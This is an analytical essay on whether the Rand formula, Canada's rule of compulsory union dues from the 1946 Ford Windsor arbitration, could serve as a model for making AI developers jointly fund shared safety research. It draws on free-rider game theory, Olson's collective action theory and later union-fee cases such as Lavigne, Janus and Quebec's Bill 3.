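# The Rand Formula as a Model for Funding Shared AI Safety Research

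## Free riders and the cost of AI safety research

The Rand formula is a rule from Canadian labour law that requires everyone covered by a union contract to pay union dues, whether or not they join the union. It is named after Ivan Rand, the judge who imposed it at Ford of Canada in 1946. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) are in a somewhat similar position to Ford's workers, because research on making AI safe often helps companies that paid nothing for it. Each company therefore has a reason to let others pay. Whether a rule like Rand's could deal with this depends on how well the analogy holds. The formula has no established place in AI policy, and an industry of rival companies differs from a workforce in important ways.

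AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, whether through a user's misuse or the system's own behaviour. Other developers can copy some of its results once they are public. Researchers have shown, for example, that a developer can keep a model from learning about biological threats by filtering that material out of its training text, and anyone who reads the research can try to build a similar filter. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, describes this finding. Developers can also copy Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in December 2022. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles, and further training then uses AI judgments of which answers are better. This saves much of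 the work of labelling harmful answers by hand. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) lists training on AI feedback among the ordinary ways a company might gather safety data.

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Few companies do this, largely because it is so expensive. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and they expect the largest training runs to cost over $1 billion by 2027 if recent growth continues. As a rough indication of the group's size, they count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a document describing how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models.

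Safety research requires these companies to commit computing power as well as pay salaries. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) points out that the same chips can serve customers, train stronger models or run safety experiments, and that computing power used for one is unavailable for the others. The line between safety and capability work is blurred, because genuine safety research sometimes also makes a model more capable. Companies need little outside encouragement to pay for that kind of safety research.

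A free rider is someone who enjoys a shared benefit without paying towards its cost. Free riding is easy when a benefit is non-excludable, meaning that nobody can practicably withhold it from those who do not pay. A public good is non-excludable, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. A published safety method is a public good, because any developer can adopt it without taking anything from the others. A club good can also be shared by many, but its providers can keep it from non-payers. The same method would be a club good if ten developers paid for it jointly and kept the details to themselves. Whether a piece of safety research is a public good or a club good therefore depends partly on whether its owners publish it, although some of the benefit goes to people outside the industry either way.

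### Five developers and one bill

Suppose five developers can each put $20 million into a common research fund, and every dollar the fund spends is worth $0.40 to each of them, for example in accidents avoided or work they need not do themselves. Each dollar then produces $2 of value across the group, so the research is worth doing. If all five pay, the fund spends $100 million, and each developer receives $40 million of benefit, for a net gain of $20 million.

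If one developer withholds its contribution, the fund spends $80 million and each of the five receives $32 million of benefit. The one that withheld nets $32 million, while the four that paid net $12 million each. If all five withhold, there is no research and everyone nets nothing.

One might think that the sensible choice for a developer depends on what it expects of the others. It doesn't, as a comparison of every case makes plain:

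| Number of other developers that pay | Net result of paying | Net result of withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$12m | $0 |
| 1 | −$4m | $8m |
| 2 | $4m | $16m |
| 3 | $12m | $24m |
| 4 | $20m | $32m |

A developer that withholds is $12 million better off in every row. If it pays in $20 million, it gets back only $8 million from its own money, and it benefits from everyone else's money either way. Game theorists call this a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as a situation in which each participant does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, but would still rather everyone contributed than no one did.

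A compulsory equal fee removes the option to free ride. If a government charges each of the five developers $20 million, none can gain $32 million by being the only one to withhold payment. The choice is then between all paying, which is worth $20 million to each, and none paying, which is worth nothing. A perfectly selfish developer would vote for the fee, though it would never have paid the same sum voluntarily.

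This depends on the benefits being roughly equal. If one of the five gained less than $0.20 from each dollar of research, it would lose money. At $0.15, for example, it would pay $20 million and get back $15 million, and it would have a fair complaint. This also depends on the fund spending the money well, since a badly run fund could leave all five with a loss.

Subsidies could also make contributing worthwhile without compulsion. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that government top up developers' voluntary contributions, with larger top-ups for projects that attract more contributors. In the five-developer case, even a flat match would work if it were large enough. If government adds $1.50 to every private dollar, a developer's dollar buys $2.50 of research, which is worth exactly $1 to that developer. Contributing becomes profitable above that matching rate, but taxpayers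 would then cover more than 60% of the cost.

### Olson on large and small groups

The general form of the argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that unless a group is small, or something forces or separately rewards its members, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests," even if they all agree on the goal. Many social scientists of his day had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. Olson's most telling example is the state, which has to tax even though it can call on patriotism, a shared culture and the usefulness of law and order. No major state in modern history has managed to support itself through voluntary contributions.

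Larger groups have more trouble funding a shared good for several reasons. As a group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, and so does the reward for contributing. It becomes less likely that a few members will gain enough to pay for everyone. Finding the members, bargaining with them and running an organisation also get more expensive. Olson quotes David Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share but a thousand cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

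The theory reaches a different conclusion about small groups, and this is the part relevant to AI. According to Olson, a single member will pay for a shared benefit alone if its share of the group's total benefit is larger than the cost divided by that total. In the five-developer case, the cost is half of the total benefit and each developer's share is a fifth, so nobody pays. Suppose instead that one large developer gains $1.20 from every dollar of research and the other four gain $0.20 each. The total is still $2, but the large developer's share is now three fifths, which is more than half, so it will pay. If it spends $20 million alone, it gets $24 million back, and the others receive $4 million each without paying. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

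Even so, the group ends up with less research than would serve it best. Returns to research presumably fall as spending rises, and the large developer will stop once another dollar brings it only a dollar of benefit. Since it gets three fifths of the total benefit, that last dollar is still worth about $1.67 to the five together.

There is also a middle range, in which no member would pay alone but each can see whether the others are paying. Olson thinks theory cannot settle the outcome here, as the table above illustrates. If three of the five equal developers pay, each nets $4 million. If one of the three pulled out, the other two would lose $4 million each and would probably stop too, leaving the one that quit with nothing. All three therefore have a reason to stay. But the two developers that don't pay net $24 million each, and every developer would rather be one of those two. The fund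 may start, or it may fail while each developer waits for the others to commit.

Frontier developers are plainly a small group in Olson's sense, with about a dozen companies compared with the thousands of members in a large union. Some of them already pay for research that their rivals can use, as Anthropic did with Constitutional AI. Under Olson's theory, such a group would produce too little shared research, but not necessarily none.

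Still, the small number of AI developers may help less than it seems to. Small groups can cooperate because members notice who is contributing, but Olson adds that this depends on what they know about one another. AI developers keep much of what they know about safety problems and internal tests private, so a company that quietly cut its safety work might go largely unnoticed. They are also competitors, unlike Hume's neighbours. In the basic example, the developer that withholds its contribution finishes $20 million ahead of each developer that pays, and can spend the difference on releasing a product sooner.

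### How much evidence there is

Bengio and colleagues classify weak incentives for safety as a market failure, in which prices leave out part of a product's cost to society. When harm is spread over many people, slow to appear or hard to trace, a company has less reason to spend money preventing it. In their example, someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that does not appear in the developer's accounts. Competition weakens the incentive further, because a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one.

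Developers' failure to bear the full cost of the harm their models cause is a different problem from free riding, though each makes the other worse. A developer that paid for all the harm its models caused might still prefer to let a rival fund the research that prevents it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* argues along similar lines that liability and insurance would put the cost of harm on developers, so the many potential victims would not have to organise, but developers would still have to work out how to pay for research that all of them could use.

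There is little direct evidence on AI companies. To support the point about diffuse harm, Bengio and colleagues cite a textbook of environmental economics, a review of tobacco regulation and a study of short-term thinking before the financial crisis. For the point about competition, they cite mostly theory, including game-theoretic models of an AI race. These sources are reasonable grounds for expecting a shortfall, but they don't measure one. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but their report finds limited evidence on whether such measures work over the long term.

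Other writing on the subject also reasons from general principles. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes systematic underinvestment in safety to free riding, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suspects a similar problem because research has large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others. In Tsoy's mathematical model, one company supplies an AI model to several competing firms, which bear the cost when it misbehaves. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it cannot collect the full value of an improvement that helps all its customers. The competing firms, however, generally spend more on making their own versions safe than would be best for the industry's profits. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, but within its limits it suggests that markets can produce much of the safety work that firms keep for themselves, and that underinvestment is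 more likely in shared safety work.

Figures on actual spending are rare. Gan reports, from Anthropic's own disclosures, that the company used about 6% of its research computing for safety in one week of 2026. OpenAI promised in 2023 that, over four years, it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem of controlling AI much more capable than people. In 2024, a group of researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The three percentages are shares of different things, and a low share doesn't by itself show free riding, since it could also reflect a view that the risks are small or that more spending would achieve little.

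Estimates of what society ought to spend are much higher. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year is justified in most of the scenarios modelled, even with no value placed on future generations. This result also comes from a model, which assumes how much the spending would reduce the risk. The theoretical case that shared safety research is underfunded is therefore strong, but the size of the shortfall is unknown.

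If the theory is right, some form of compulsion is an obvious remedy to consider, and Olson studied it most closely in unions. Everyone in a workplace gets the higher wages and better conditions that a union wins, whether or not they join. A few unions kept their members by offering private benefits such as insurance, but Olson concluded that most large ones survived because membership was compulsory. In the five-developer example, however, the fee alone changed the outcome, and no developer had to join anything. That difference could matter a great deal to a company wary of joining a body that its competitors might run. Could a government make AI developers pay for the safety research they share without also making them join the organisation that carries it out?

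## Justice Rand's 1946 award at Ford of Canada

The dispute at Ford of Canada raised the equivalent question for a workforce. Rand (1946), in *Ford Motor Co. of Canada v. International Union United Automobile, Aircraft*, attached conditions to the compulsory dues, including duties for the union and a right for non-members to vote on strikes. Today "the Rand formula" usually means only the compulsory dues, but Rand relied heavily on the conditions to argue that the dues were fair.

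### Union security before the award

In February 1944 the Canadian government required employers in wartime industries to bargain with any union that had majority support in a workplace. The order, P.C. 1003, did nothing to secure a union's income. Smith (2024) points out in *Workers in Saskatchewan Now Have a Clear-Cut Bill of Rights* that it made no provision for the check-off, in which the employer deducts union dues from wages and passes them to the union.

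P.C. 1003 also let employers insist on proof of majority support whenever a contract came up for renewal, as Dion (1975) explains in *L'origine de la formule Rand*. This gave unions a new reason to worry about their numbers, so they pressed for "union security", meaning contract terms that protect a union's membership or income. When talks failed, government conciliation boards recommended terms. By the end of 1945, 125 boards had reported on disputes involving union security, and 90 had recommended some form of it.

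These recommendations and the contracts already in force were the formula's forerunners. Dion surveyed Quebec's union contracts from 1944 to 1946 and found a union security clause in 58.6% of them. The most common kind, found in 27% of contracts, required every employee to belong to the union, and the check-off was the second most common. Dion names no earlier scheme that charged workers who stayed outside the union, and Alfred Charpentier, the head of Canada's Catholic unions, welcomed the award as the first decision to recognise a union's right to payment for services rendered. In the 2010 lecture *How Justice Rand Devised His Famous Formula*, Kaplan attributes part of the novelty to the concessions that Rand demanded from the union in return for its money.

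### The Windsor strike

Ford's Canadian plant stood in Windsor, Ontario, across the river from Detroit. Its workers belonged to Local 200 of the United Automobile Workers (UAW), an American union with Canadian branches. In 1941 Ford had given the UAW in the United States a check-off and a union shop, which requires every employee to join the union within a set time of being hired. Windsor had neither, and officials of Local 200 had to collect dues by hand from thousands of members every month. Unifor's *The Ford Windsor Strike 1945*, a union history, describes this as a full-time activity that made it hard for the union to do anything else.

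The workers walked out on 12 September 1945, after about 18 months of negotiation. They later shut down the plant's power house, and in early November strikers and their supporters blocked the surrounding streets with well over a thousand vehicles, some of them stolen. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Windsor Ford Strike of 1945* reports that about 8,000 workers from other car plants struck in sympathy. Members of Local 200 voted down a government plan for arbitration, then accepted it in December.

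Histories of the strike agree that it lasted 99 days but give different end dates. It almost certainly ended on 19 December, the 99th day counting from 12 September. The Evening Star's *Strike Called Off* (1945) supports this date with a report, sent from Windsor on the 19th, that the workers voted to return. The Canadian Labour Congress' *1945* gives 9 December, Unifor the 16th and Dion the 20th. Estimates of the workforce range from 9,500 to 14,000. Rand put the number the union represented at about 9,500.

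Both sides promised in advance to obey the arbitrator. The government chose Ivan Rand, a judge of the Supreme Court of Canada, after lobbying by Paul Martin, a minister who represented Windsor in parliament. According to the Canadian Labour Congress, the strikers accepted arbitration only after Martin assured them of a "sympathetic" arbitrator. Rand heard nearly six days of evidence in January 1946 and issued the award on the 29th.

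Rand had no law to apply, because neither side claimed that the other had broken a contract or violated a legal right. He explained in paragraph 2 that he would have to rely on principles that Canadian public opinion already accepted. The award is therefore mostly an argument about what is fair and workable, which makes it easier to apply to other settings, and easier to dispute, than a ruling on the wording of a statute.

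### Why Rand refused a union shop

Ford's lawyer, John Aylesworth, opposed any form of union security. In Kaplan's account of the hearing, Aylesworth argued that Local 200 already had its majority and could bargain without further help. He warned that the union would use any power it gained to deprive people of their jobs. He also wanted safeguards, such as a right to sue the union for breach of contract and an impartial tribunal for workers in conflict with it.

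In paragraph 22, Rand explains why he refused a union shop, in which a worker expelled by the union must also lose the job. A quarrel inside the union could force Ford to dismiss an employee it wanted to keep, and a vindictive official could deprive a worker of their living. Rand also appeals to a right to seek work and to work without belonging to any organised group. He granted that society at large has similar power over individuals, but he thought it better to withhold that power from smaller bodies, especially from a union with so little experience.

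Rand refused to impose a union shop on an employer that objected, but he did not think union shops were always wrong. In paragraph 23 he listed printers, dockers, miners and many others whose employers had agreed to compulsory membership, and noted that Ford had accepted it for more than 100,000 workers in the United States. This position is slightly awkward, because if compulsory membership violates a worker's freedom, it is hard to see why the employer's consent should matter, since the freedom doesn't belong to the employer. Rand admitted that such agreements destroyed the individual's right against the union, and suggested that the matter might have to be left to legislation.

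### Why everyone should pay

The argument for compulsory dues begins in paragraph 18, where Rand asked what could weaken the union. An employer might undermine it, a rival union might draw away its members, or the workers might fail to hold together. The law now forbade the first, and Local 200 had no serious rival, so the remaining danger was disunity among the workers.

Paragraph 24 then describes free riding without using the term. All the employees gained from what the union did, and Rand doubted that anything caused more resentment in a plant than non-members' "sharing of the fruits of unionist work and courage". Ford had admitted that the union had won substantial benefits for employees, some over the company's opposition. Rand concluded that it would be fair to make every employee contribute to the cost of administering "the law of their employment", meaning the union contract.

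A board of arbitrators in Quebec soon rejected this reasoning in a dispute over asbestos workers. Its majority, in *The Rand Formula in the Asbestos Decision* (1950), observed that associations often benefit non-members, who do not owe dues as a result. A town can tax residents for services they never use, but only because the law gives it that power. In the majority's view, a union could tax only its members. The dissenting arbitrator replied that the employer had not tried to show that compulsory dues had caused any trouble, and that employees could get a fair hearing only through a recognised union.

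The majority had a point, since someone who plants a front garden can't bill the neighbours for the view, however much they enjoy it. If Rand had relied on the benefit alone, his argument would fail for the same reason. But in paragraph 25 he added that a union in a plant like Ford's could not be expected to hold together without help. The work needed little training, and an annual lay-off disrupted the membership. The union also had little to offer apart from the contract, whereas unions in some other trades had social activities and benefit schemes that gave members a personal reason to stay. All the workers at Ford therefore depended on a union that many of them had little reason to pay for. In paragraph 26 Rand concluded that they "must take the burden along with the benefit".

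Rand said less about workers who might gain nothing. In paragraph 24, he dismissed any attempt to measure the benefits in a particular case as irrelevant, because the employees as a body needed a union's protection. In the earlier example of five AI developers, one that got back only $0.15 from each dollar of research had a fair complaint against an equal fee. A Ford worker who could have struck a better bargain alone would have had the same complaint, and Rand gave no real answer to it. The omission perhaps mattered little at Ford because the sums were small. Kaplan puts the dues at $1 a month, compared with the fine of $3 a day that Rand set for joining an unauthorised strike. The omission would matter much more if the fee were large or the benefits very uneven.

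### Paying without a voice

Rand himself raised the most obvious objection, that non-members would be paying into funds whose spending they could not directly control. In paragraph 28, he replied that they would pay only what members were willing to pay for much the same benefits. Excessive dues would therefore hurt members too. Any employee could also join the union and get a say in its affairs without depending on it to keep their job. Non-members would also gain a vote on whether to strike, which Rand considered much more important to them than a say over the dues.

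Dion reprints a critical editorial from the Montreal *Gazette*, published the day after the award, which invoked the principle of no taxation without representation. Its writer argued that freedom to join was irrelevant, since Ford would still be taking money from people who did not want to join. A Quebec employers' association made the same complaint and proposed an alternative, which it credited to J. C. Cameron, a professor at Queen's University. Under his plan, the non-members' payments would go into a separate fund, and an independent commission would use them to meet the expenses of the union contract.

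Cameron's plan would have met the objection fairly well, because non-members would have paid for the service they received without financing an organisation they had chosen to avoid. But it would have removed an incentive that Rand wanted to create. In paragraph 27 he hoped that people who had to pay dues anyway would decide to join, and that a larger and more interested membership would make the union more responsible. This was consistent with his defence of the right to stay out, since workers who did so kept their jobs, but he never meant the fee to be neutral about membership. It is unknown whether the fee had the effect he hoped for. Dion reports that nobody had investigated this in the thirty years after the award.

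### Rand's conditions

Eight features of the award help show how closely another scheme resembles it. They all come from Rand's text, though he did not set them out in this form, and this report calls them "Rand's conditions".

1. There is a defined bargaining unit, meaning the group of workers under one union contract. The dues apply to everyone in it and to nobody else.
2. The common benefit is an admitted fact. At Ford the admission came from the employer, though, and not from the non-members who would have to pay.
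3. A majority of the workers chooses the bargaining agent, the body that negotiates for everyone in the unit, and can replace it.
4. The fee equals the general dues that members pay. It excludes the union's entrance fee, as well as special charges for benefits that non-members do not share, such as union insurance.
5. Membership is open to all. Any employee who pays the entrance fee and follows the union's rules has a right to join.
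6. The employer collects the fee at source. Ford had to deduct it from wages, hold it in trust for the local union and hand it over by the tenth of the next month. Paying was a condition of working there.
7. The agent has duties, and it loses the fee for a time if it neglects them.
8. Non-members vote on strikes.

The fourth condition is looser than it may seem, because Rand let the union collect dues for "general union purposes", which could cover much besides bargaining with Ford. The Quebec majority in *The Rand Formula in the Asbestos Decision* also objected to this, reasoning that a member's dues bought every advantage a union could offer, so it was unjust to charge an outsider the same amount for the contract alone. Canadian courts later had to decide the limits of such spending.

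Most of the detailed rules are in paragraph 32 and mainly concern strikes. Before calling a strike, the union had to hold a secret ballot of all employees under the contract, supervised by an official of Ontario's labour department. A majority of those voting had to support the strike. André Roy's French translation, *Décision touchant la sécurité syndicale dans le conflit Ford 1946* (1975), also includes a time limit of two months from the ballot, which is missing from the English text.

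If workers stopped work without such a vote, the union had 72 hours to repudiate the strike in writing and declare any picket line illegal. Rand set these penalties:

| Breach | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A worker takes part in an unauthorised strike | A fine of $3 for each day of absence, and the loss of a year's seniority for each continuous absence of a week or part of a week |
| The union calls a strike without a ballot, or fails to repudiate an unauthorised general strike | No deduction of dues for two to six months |
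| The union fails to repudiate an unauthorised partial strike | No deduction of dues for one to four months |

The longest suspension would have cost the union $57,000, half a year's dues at $1 a month from 9,500 workers. Ford could choose any length above the minimum, but the union could appeal to an independent umpire. The magazine of the Canadian Congress of Labour, which Dion quotes, warned that a hostile management might deliberately provoke an unauthorised strike, but said the umpire would probably be enough protection.

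The loss of seniority was a harsher penalty than the fine. Seniority helped decide who kept their job in a lay-off, and Kaplan notes that more than 5,000 Ford employees had continued to accumulate it while serving in the armed forces. Many were returning as the company cut production after the war, and a striker who lost a year of seniority could easily fall behind them.

Rand also gave the workers a way to replace the union. Once the contract had run for ten months, a quarter of the employees under it could ask the Ontario labour minister for a secret ballot to choose a bargaining agent, provided that at least a year had passed since any previous ballot. The existing union would stay in place until a majority of the employees had chosen another. Kaplan points out that Rand did not give them the option of having no union.

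These rules explain why Ford could accept an award that guaranteed the union an income. The company had suffered repeated wildcat strikes, which workers begin without their union's approval. Under the award, the union would lose money if it did not try to stop them. Rand recorded in paragraph 29 that Aylesworth conceded the scheme went quite a way towards meeting his objections to a union shop.

### Two limits on the argument

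In paragraph 25, Rand limited his reasoning to mass production, where most workers were only semi-skilled. He thought that craftsmen had a better individual understanding of why they needed a union, and that one could not expect the same of assembly-line workers, who as a class had to be governed "more or less in the mass". The passage is condescending, but it is also part of his argument. A union of skilled workers might win enough voluntary support to do without compulsory dues, which would weaken the case for imposing them.

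Olson's theory casts some doubt on this, because it implies that the size of the group and the lack of private benefits mattered more at Ford than the workers' skill or understanding. AI developers are few and could hardly claim not to know their common interests, so they fit neither Rand's own reasoning nor Olson's clearest case.

Rand stated the other limit explicitly in paragraph 31, where he denied that the device was "of general applicability". Its main purpose was to let this particular union function properly, and elsewhere it might defeat that purpose "by lessening the necessity for self-development". An organisation with a guaranteed income can become complacent because it doesn't have to persuade people to pay by showing them that it is useful. At Ford, the threat of being replaced or having its dues suspended gave the union some reason to perform well, so copying the compulsory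 fee without those threats would be risky.

Dion holds that Rand meant the dues, the strike ballot and the penalties to be inseparable, but that later contracts generally kept only the dues. He mainly blames employers, who opposed the whole award and so left unions free to bargain for the part they liked. Unions naturally did not ask for penalties against themselves. The change came early, since the clause that the Quebec arbitrators struck out was already known as the Rand formula, though they remarked that it was only part of what Rand had proposed.

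The results at Ford were mixed. Kaplan reports that formal complaints from workers declined after the award and that the union did not strike again until 1954. It is hard to tell how much Rand's terms contributed, since the company had also finally accepted the union as permanent. The right to remain outside the union did not last long. According to a labour history that Dion cites, Local 200 had a full union shop at Ford by 1955, and the contract of December 1973 still required new employees to join.

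## Union fees since 1946: permitted uses and the effect of making them optional

Rand denied that his formula was generally applicable, but Canadian legislatures later applied it to most unionised workplaces. Manitoba made dues deduction compulsory in 1972 and Quebec in 1977. Ontario followed in 1980 and the federal parliament in 1984, though both of their laws require deduction only if the union asks for it. Other statutes merely allowed employers and unions to agree to deductions. The legislatures generally kept the compulsory payment and left out Rand's penalties for unauthorised strikes.

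Under section 70 of the Canada Labour Code, which is federal law, a worker whose religion forbids paying a union can ask the labour board for an exemption, but must give the same amount to a charity. Because the exemption saves the worker no money, nobody has a financial reason to invent a religious objection.

### The duty to serve people who don't pay

Non-members share in what a union wins largely because of labour law. In Canada and the United States, once a majority has chosen a union, the union bargains for everyone in the bargaining unit. Neither a rival union nor an individual worker can normally negotiate separate terms. In return, the union owes members and non-members a duty of fair representation, which forbids it to discriminate against any of them or treat them arbitrarily or in bad faith.

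Bester Steele was a Black locomotive fireman in Alabama whose union refused to admit Black workers and negotiated limits on the jobs they could hold. In *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* (1944), the US Supreme Court held that a union with the sole right to bargain for a group of workers must represent all of them fairly. This duty of fair representation began as a protection against such abuse. Canadian legislatures later wrote similar duties into law, and Quebec did so in the same 1977 reform that made dues compulsory.

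A union's duty to represent non-members fairly covers enforcing the contract as well as negotiating it. If an employer dismisses a non-member without good cause, the union may have to take the case to arbitration and pay for it. The Supreme Court of Canada explained in *Canadian Merchant Service Guild v. Gagnon* (1984) that a union can drop a grievance if it decides honestly and after seriously considering the case and what is at stake for the worker. It can't drop a grievance on the grounds that the worker never joined.

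The benefit of a union contract is therefore non-excludable by law. Without that law, an employer could easily pay union members a dollar an hour more than everyone else. The main alternative is members-only bargaining, in which a union negotiates only for its members. New Zealand works roughly this way, because a collective agreement there generally covers only members of the union that signed it. In practice, employers often give other staff the same terms, which is simpler for employers but gives staff less reason to join. Some benefits, such as better ventilation in a factory, are also hard to limit to members.

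Reserving safety research for the developers that pay for it would be the equivalent of members-only bargaining, but it would leave other developers' models less safe. A research body required by law to publish everything would, much like a union, have a duty to serve everyone and a good argument for charging them.

### *Lavigne* and the limits of union spending

The Supreme Court of Canada eventually had to decide whether the "general union purposes" that Rand had allowed could include politics.

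Francis Lavigne taught at a community college in Ontario and had never joined the Ontario Public Service Employees Union, but a Rand formula clause made him pay it the equivalent of full dues. According to the summary of the Supreme Court of Canada's *Lavigne v. Ontario Public Service Employees Union et al* (1991), he opposed a strike in 1984 and kept teaching through it. Ontario law treated everyone in the bargaining unit as on strike, so he received no salary, and as a non-member he was not given strike pay.

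Lavigne objected to how the union used his money. *Lavigne v. OPSEU* (Etherington, 1991) lists contributions to a political party, disarmament campaigns, striking coal miners in Britain and a campaign for free choice on abortion among the spending he challenged. The union had also opposed public spending on a domed stadium in Toronto. Lavigne accepted that he could be made to pay for bargaining, but argued that making him pay for these causes violated his freedoms of association and expression under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

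The trial judge largely agreed and ordered the union to set up an opt-out procedure for objectors. In an earlier article, *Freedom of Association and Compulsory Union Dues* (1987), Etherington pointed out that the judge's test, which separated spending on bargaining from other spending, was the same as the one used in the United States. Ontario's Court of Appeal reversed the decision because it regarded a union's spending as a private matter to which the Charter did not apply.

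All seven judges of the Supreme Court ruled against Lavigne. They held that the Charter did apply, but only because the colleges' bargaining agency was part of government, so similar clauses in private companies' contracts generally remained outside it. They also agreed that the dues did not violate his freedom of expression. They disagreed about whether freedom of association includes a freedom not to associate:

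| Judges | Does the Charter protect a freedom not to associate? | Did the dues infringe it? |
|---|---|---|
| La Forest, Sopinka and Gonthier | Yes, broadly | Yes, but the infringement was justified |
| McLachlin | Yes, against being forced to conform to an ideology | No |
| Wilson, L'Heureux-Dubé and Cory | No | No |

Gérard La Forest thought that workers could be made to combine to bargain over their jobs, since that purpose justified bringing them together, but that compelling them to support causes beyond the bargaining unit's immediate concerns infringed their freedom. Section 1 of the Charter permits reasonable limits on rights, however, and he found two reasons to allow this limit. Unions needed money to influence the political and economic conditions in which they bargained, and their members should decide how to spend it. He also admitted that the line between workplace matters and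 other causes depends partly on one's politics, and he did not want courts drawing it case by case.

An opt-out would also have given people less reason to join the union. In a passage reproduced in the CAW Law Report (1991), a bulletin of the Canadian auto workers' union, La Forest reasoned that one attraction of membership is a vote on how the union spends one's money. That attraction would be weaker for people who could withhold the money. Rand had similarly hoped that compulsory dues would bring workers into the union.

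Beverley McLachlin argued more simply that paying under the Rand formula does not associate anyone with the union's ideas. The formula exists so that people can pay for a service while visibly declining to join, and nobody assumes that a taxpayer supports everything the government does. Bertha Wilson also relied on the comparison with taxes, and warned that the American approach had produced "an endless train of disputes". She also thought it would be one-sided to let an objector use freedom of association to attack a union's objectives, such as winning a strike, when the Court had earlier held that the same freedom did not protect them.

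The tax comparison is helpful but incomplete, because taxpayers can vote for the government that spends their money, whereas Lavigne had to join an organisation he disliked to get a say over his dues. McLachlin's argument answers Lavigne's complaint that he was made to appear to support the union's causes, but not really his complaint that he was paying for them.

A compulsory research fund would need its own rules about what spending is permitted. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour would clearly qualify, while a campaign for a moratorium on new models probably wouldn't. But developers could reasonably disagree about whether the fund should be allowed to pay for a study concluding that governments should require such tests.

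### From *Abood* to *Janus*

American courts enforced a version of the limit on union spending that La Forest declined to enforce. In *Abood v. Detroit Board of Education* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that public employers could make non-members pay their share of the cost of bargaining, administering the contract and handling grievances. The union could not spend an objector's money on political causes unrelated to that work. The Court accepted that the fees prevented free riding and supported a stable system in which an employer dealt with one union instead of several rivals.

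The compromise lasted until 2018. Mark Janus worked for the state of Illinois in a unit represented by the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME). He refused to join the union because he opposed many of its positions, according to the political scientist DiSalvo. He still had to pay about $45 a month, or 78% of full dues. In *Janus v. AFSCME*, the Supreme Court overruled *Abood* 5–4 and held that public employers could not take any fee from a worker who had not clearly consented to it. The ruling applies to 5.9 million state and local employees with union contracts, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Public-Sector Unions After Janus*. It did not end compulsory fees in private companies.

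Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, argued that bargaining with a government is itself political, because public employees' pay and pensions affect taxes and public services. He concluded that *Abood*'s distinction between bargaining and political spending could not protect objectors, since making Janus pay for bargaining forced him to subsidise speech on public questions. Farmers have raised the same objection to some compulsory levies.

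Alito then addressed free riding, noting that many organisations lobby for things that benefit people outside their membership. A group that campaigns for older people, for example, can't charge every pensioner for its work. Janus also denied that he was getting a free ride, and compared himself to someone "shanghaied for an unwanted voyage". Alito regarded the duty of fair representation as a condition of a union's exclusive right to speak for the workers. Unions clearly valued this right, since they sought it even where they could not charge compulsory fees. If handling non-members' grievances was too expensive, the union could charge those workers individually for the service.

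Elena Kagan replied for the dissenting judges that a union differs from an ordinary lobbying group because the law requires it to serve people who don't pay. Even a worker who strongly supports the union is therefore better off keeping the money, which is the dilemma Olson described. Kagan also thought Alito had answered the wrong question about exclusive bargaining. Unions might well still want the role without compulsory fees, but they might not be able to afford to do it properly. In her view, a state that wanted a stable, adequately funded bargaining partner was making an ordinary decision about managing its workforce, and the Court should have left that decision alone.

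Alito is right that a benefit does not by itself create a debt, as the Quebec arbitrators had said of the asbestos workers. But Kagan points to the union's legal duty to provide the benefit, which is absent from Alito's example of older people. Charging to handle grievances would solve only part of the problem, because a union can't negotiate a pay scale for the whole unit and then bill each worker for using it.

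Janus's complaint about the unwanted voyage is harder to dismiss, and AI developers could make a similar one. A company that considers a line of safety research misguided is not free-riding when its rivals fund it. A majority vote on the research programme might be a fair way to settle the disagreement, though it would not prove the company wrong.

### Quebec's optional dues

Quebec has recently tried a compromise of its own. The Québec Official Publisher's *Bill 3* (2026) contains a law that the government introduced in October 2025 and the legislature passed on 2 April 2026. It divides union dues into principal dues, which remain compulsory, and optional dues, which alone can pay for two kinds of activity:

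- Legal challenges to the validity of laws and regulations, unless the challenge is part of representing an employee under the contract or a defence in a case.
- Participation in social movements, and advertising aimed at people other than members, if the subject is politically partisan, concerns one of those legal challenges or is unrelated to working conditions.

The original bill had four categories. *Adoption of Bill 3*, a statement by the FIQ, a Quebec nurses' union, lists the reduction in categories among the concessions the union won.

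The dues are optional only for the bargaining unit as a whole. Everyone in the unit, including non-members, can vote on them by secret ballot at least once a year, and the majority's decision binds them all. If this law had applied to Lavigne, he could have voted against the union's political spending without joining the union, but he would still have had to pay if the majority approved it. The MEI, a free-market think tank, wanted each worker to have the right to refuse. Alberta had already moved in that direction with a 2020 law that requires unions to get each worker's consent before collecting dues for political causes.

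Under the Quebec law, only union members can vote on the amount of the principal dues. Non-members can vote only on the optional dues, which are likely to be the smaller part of what they pay. Separate rules for construction workers limit the vote on optional dues to members as well.

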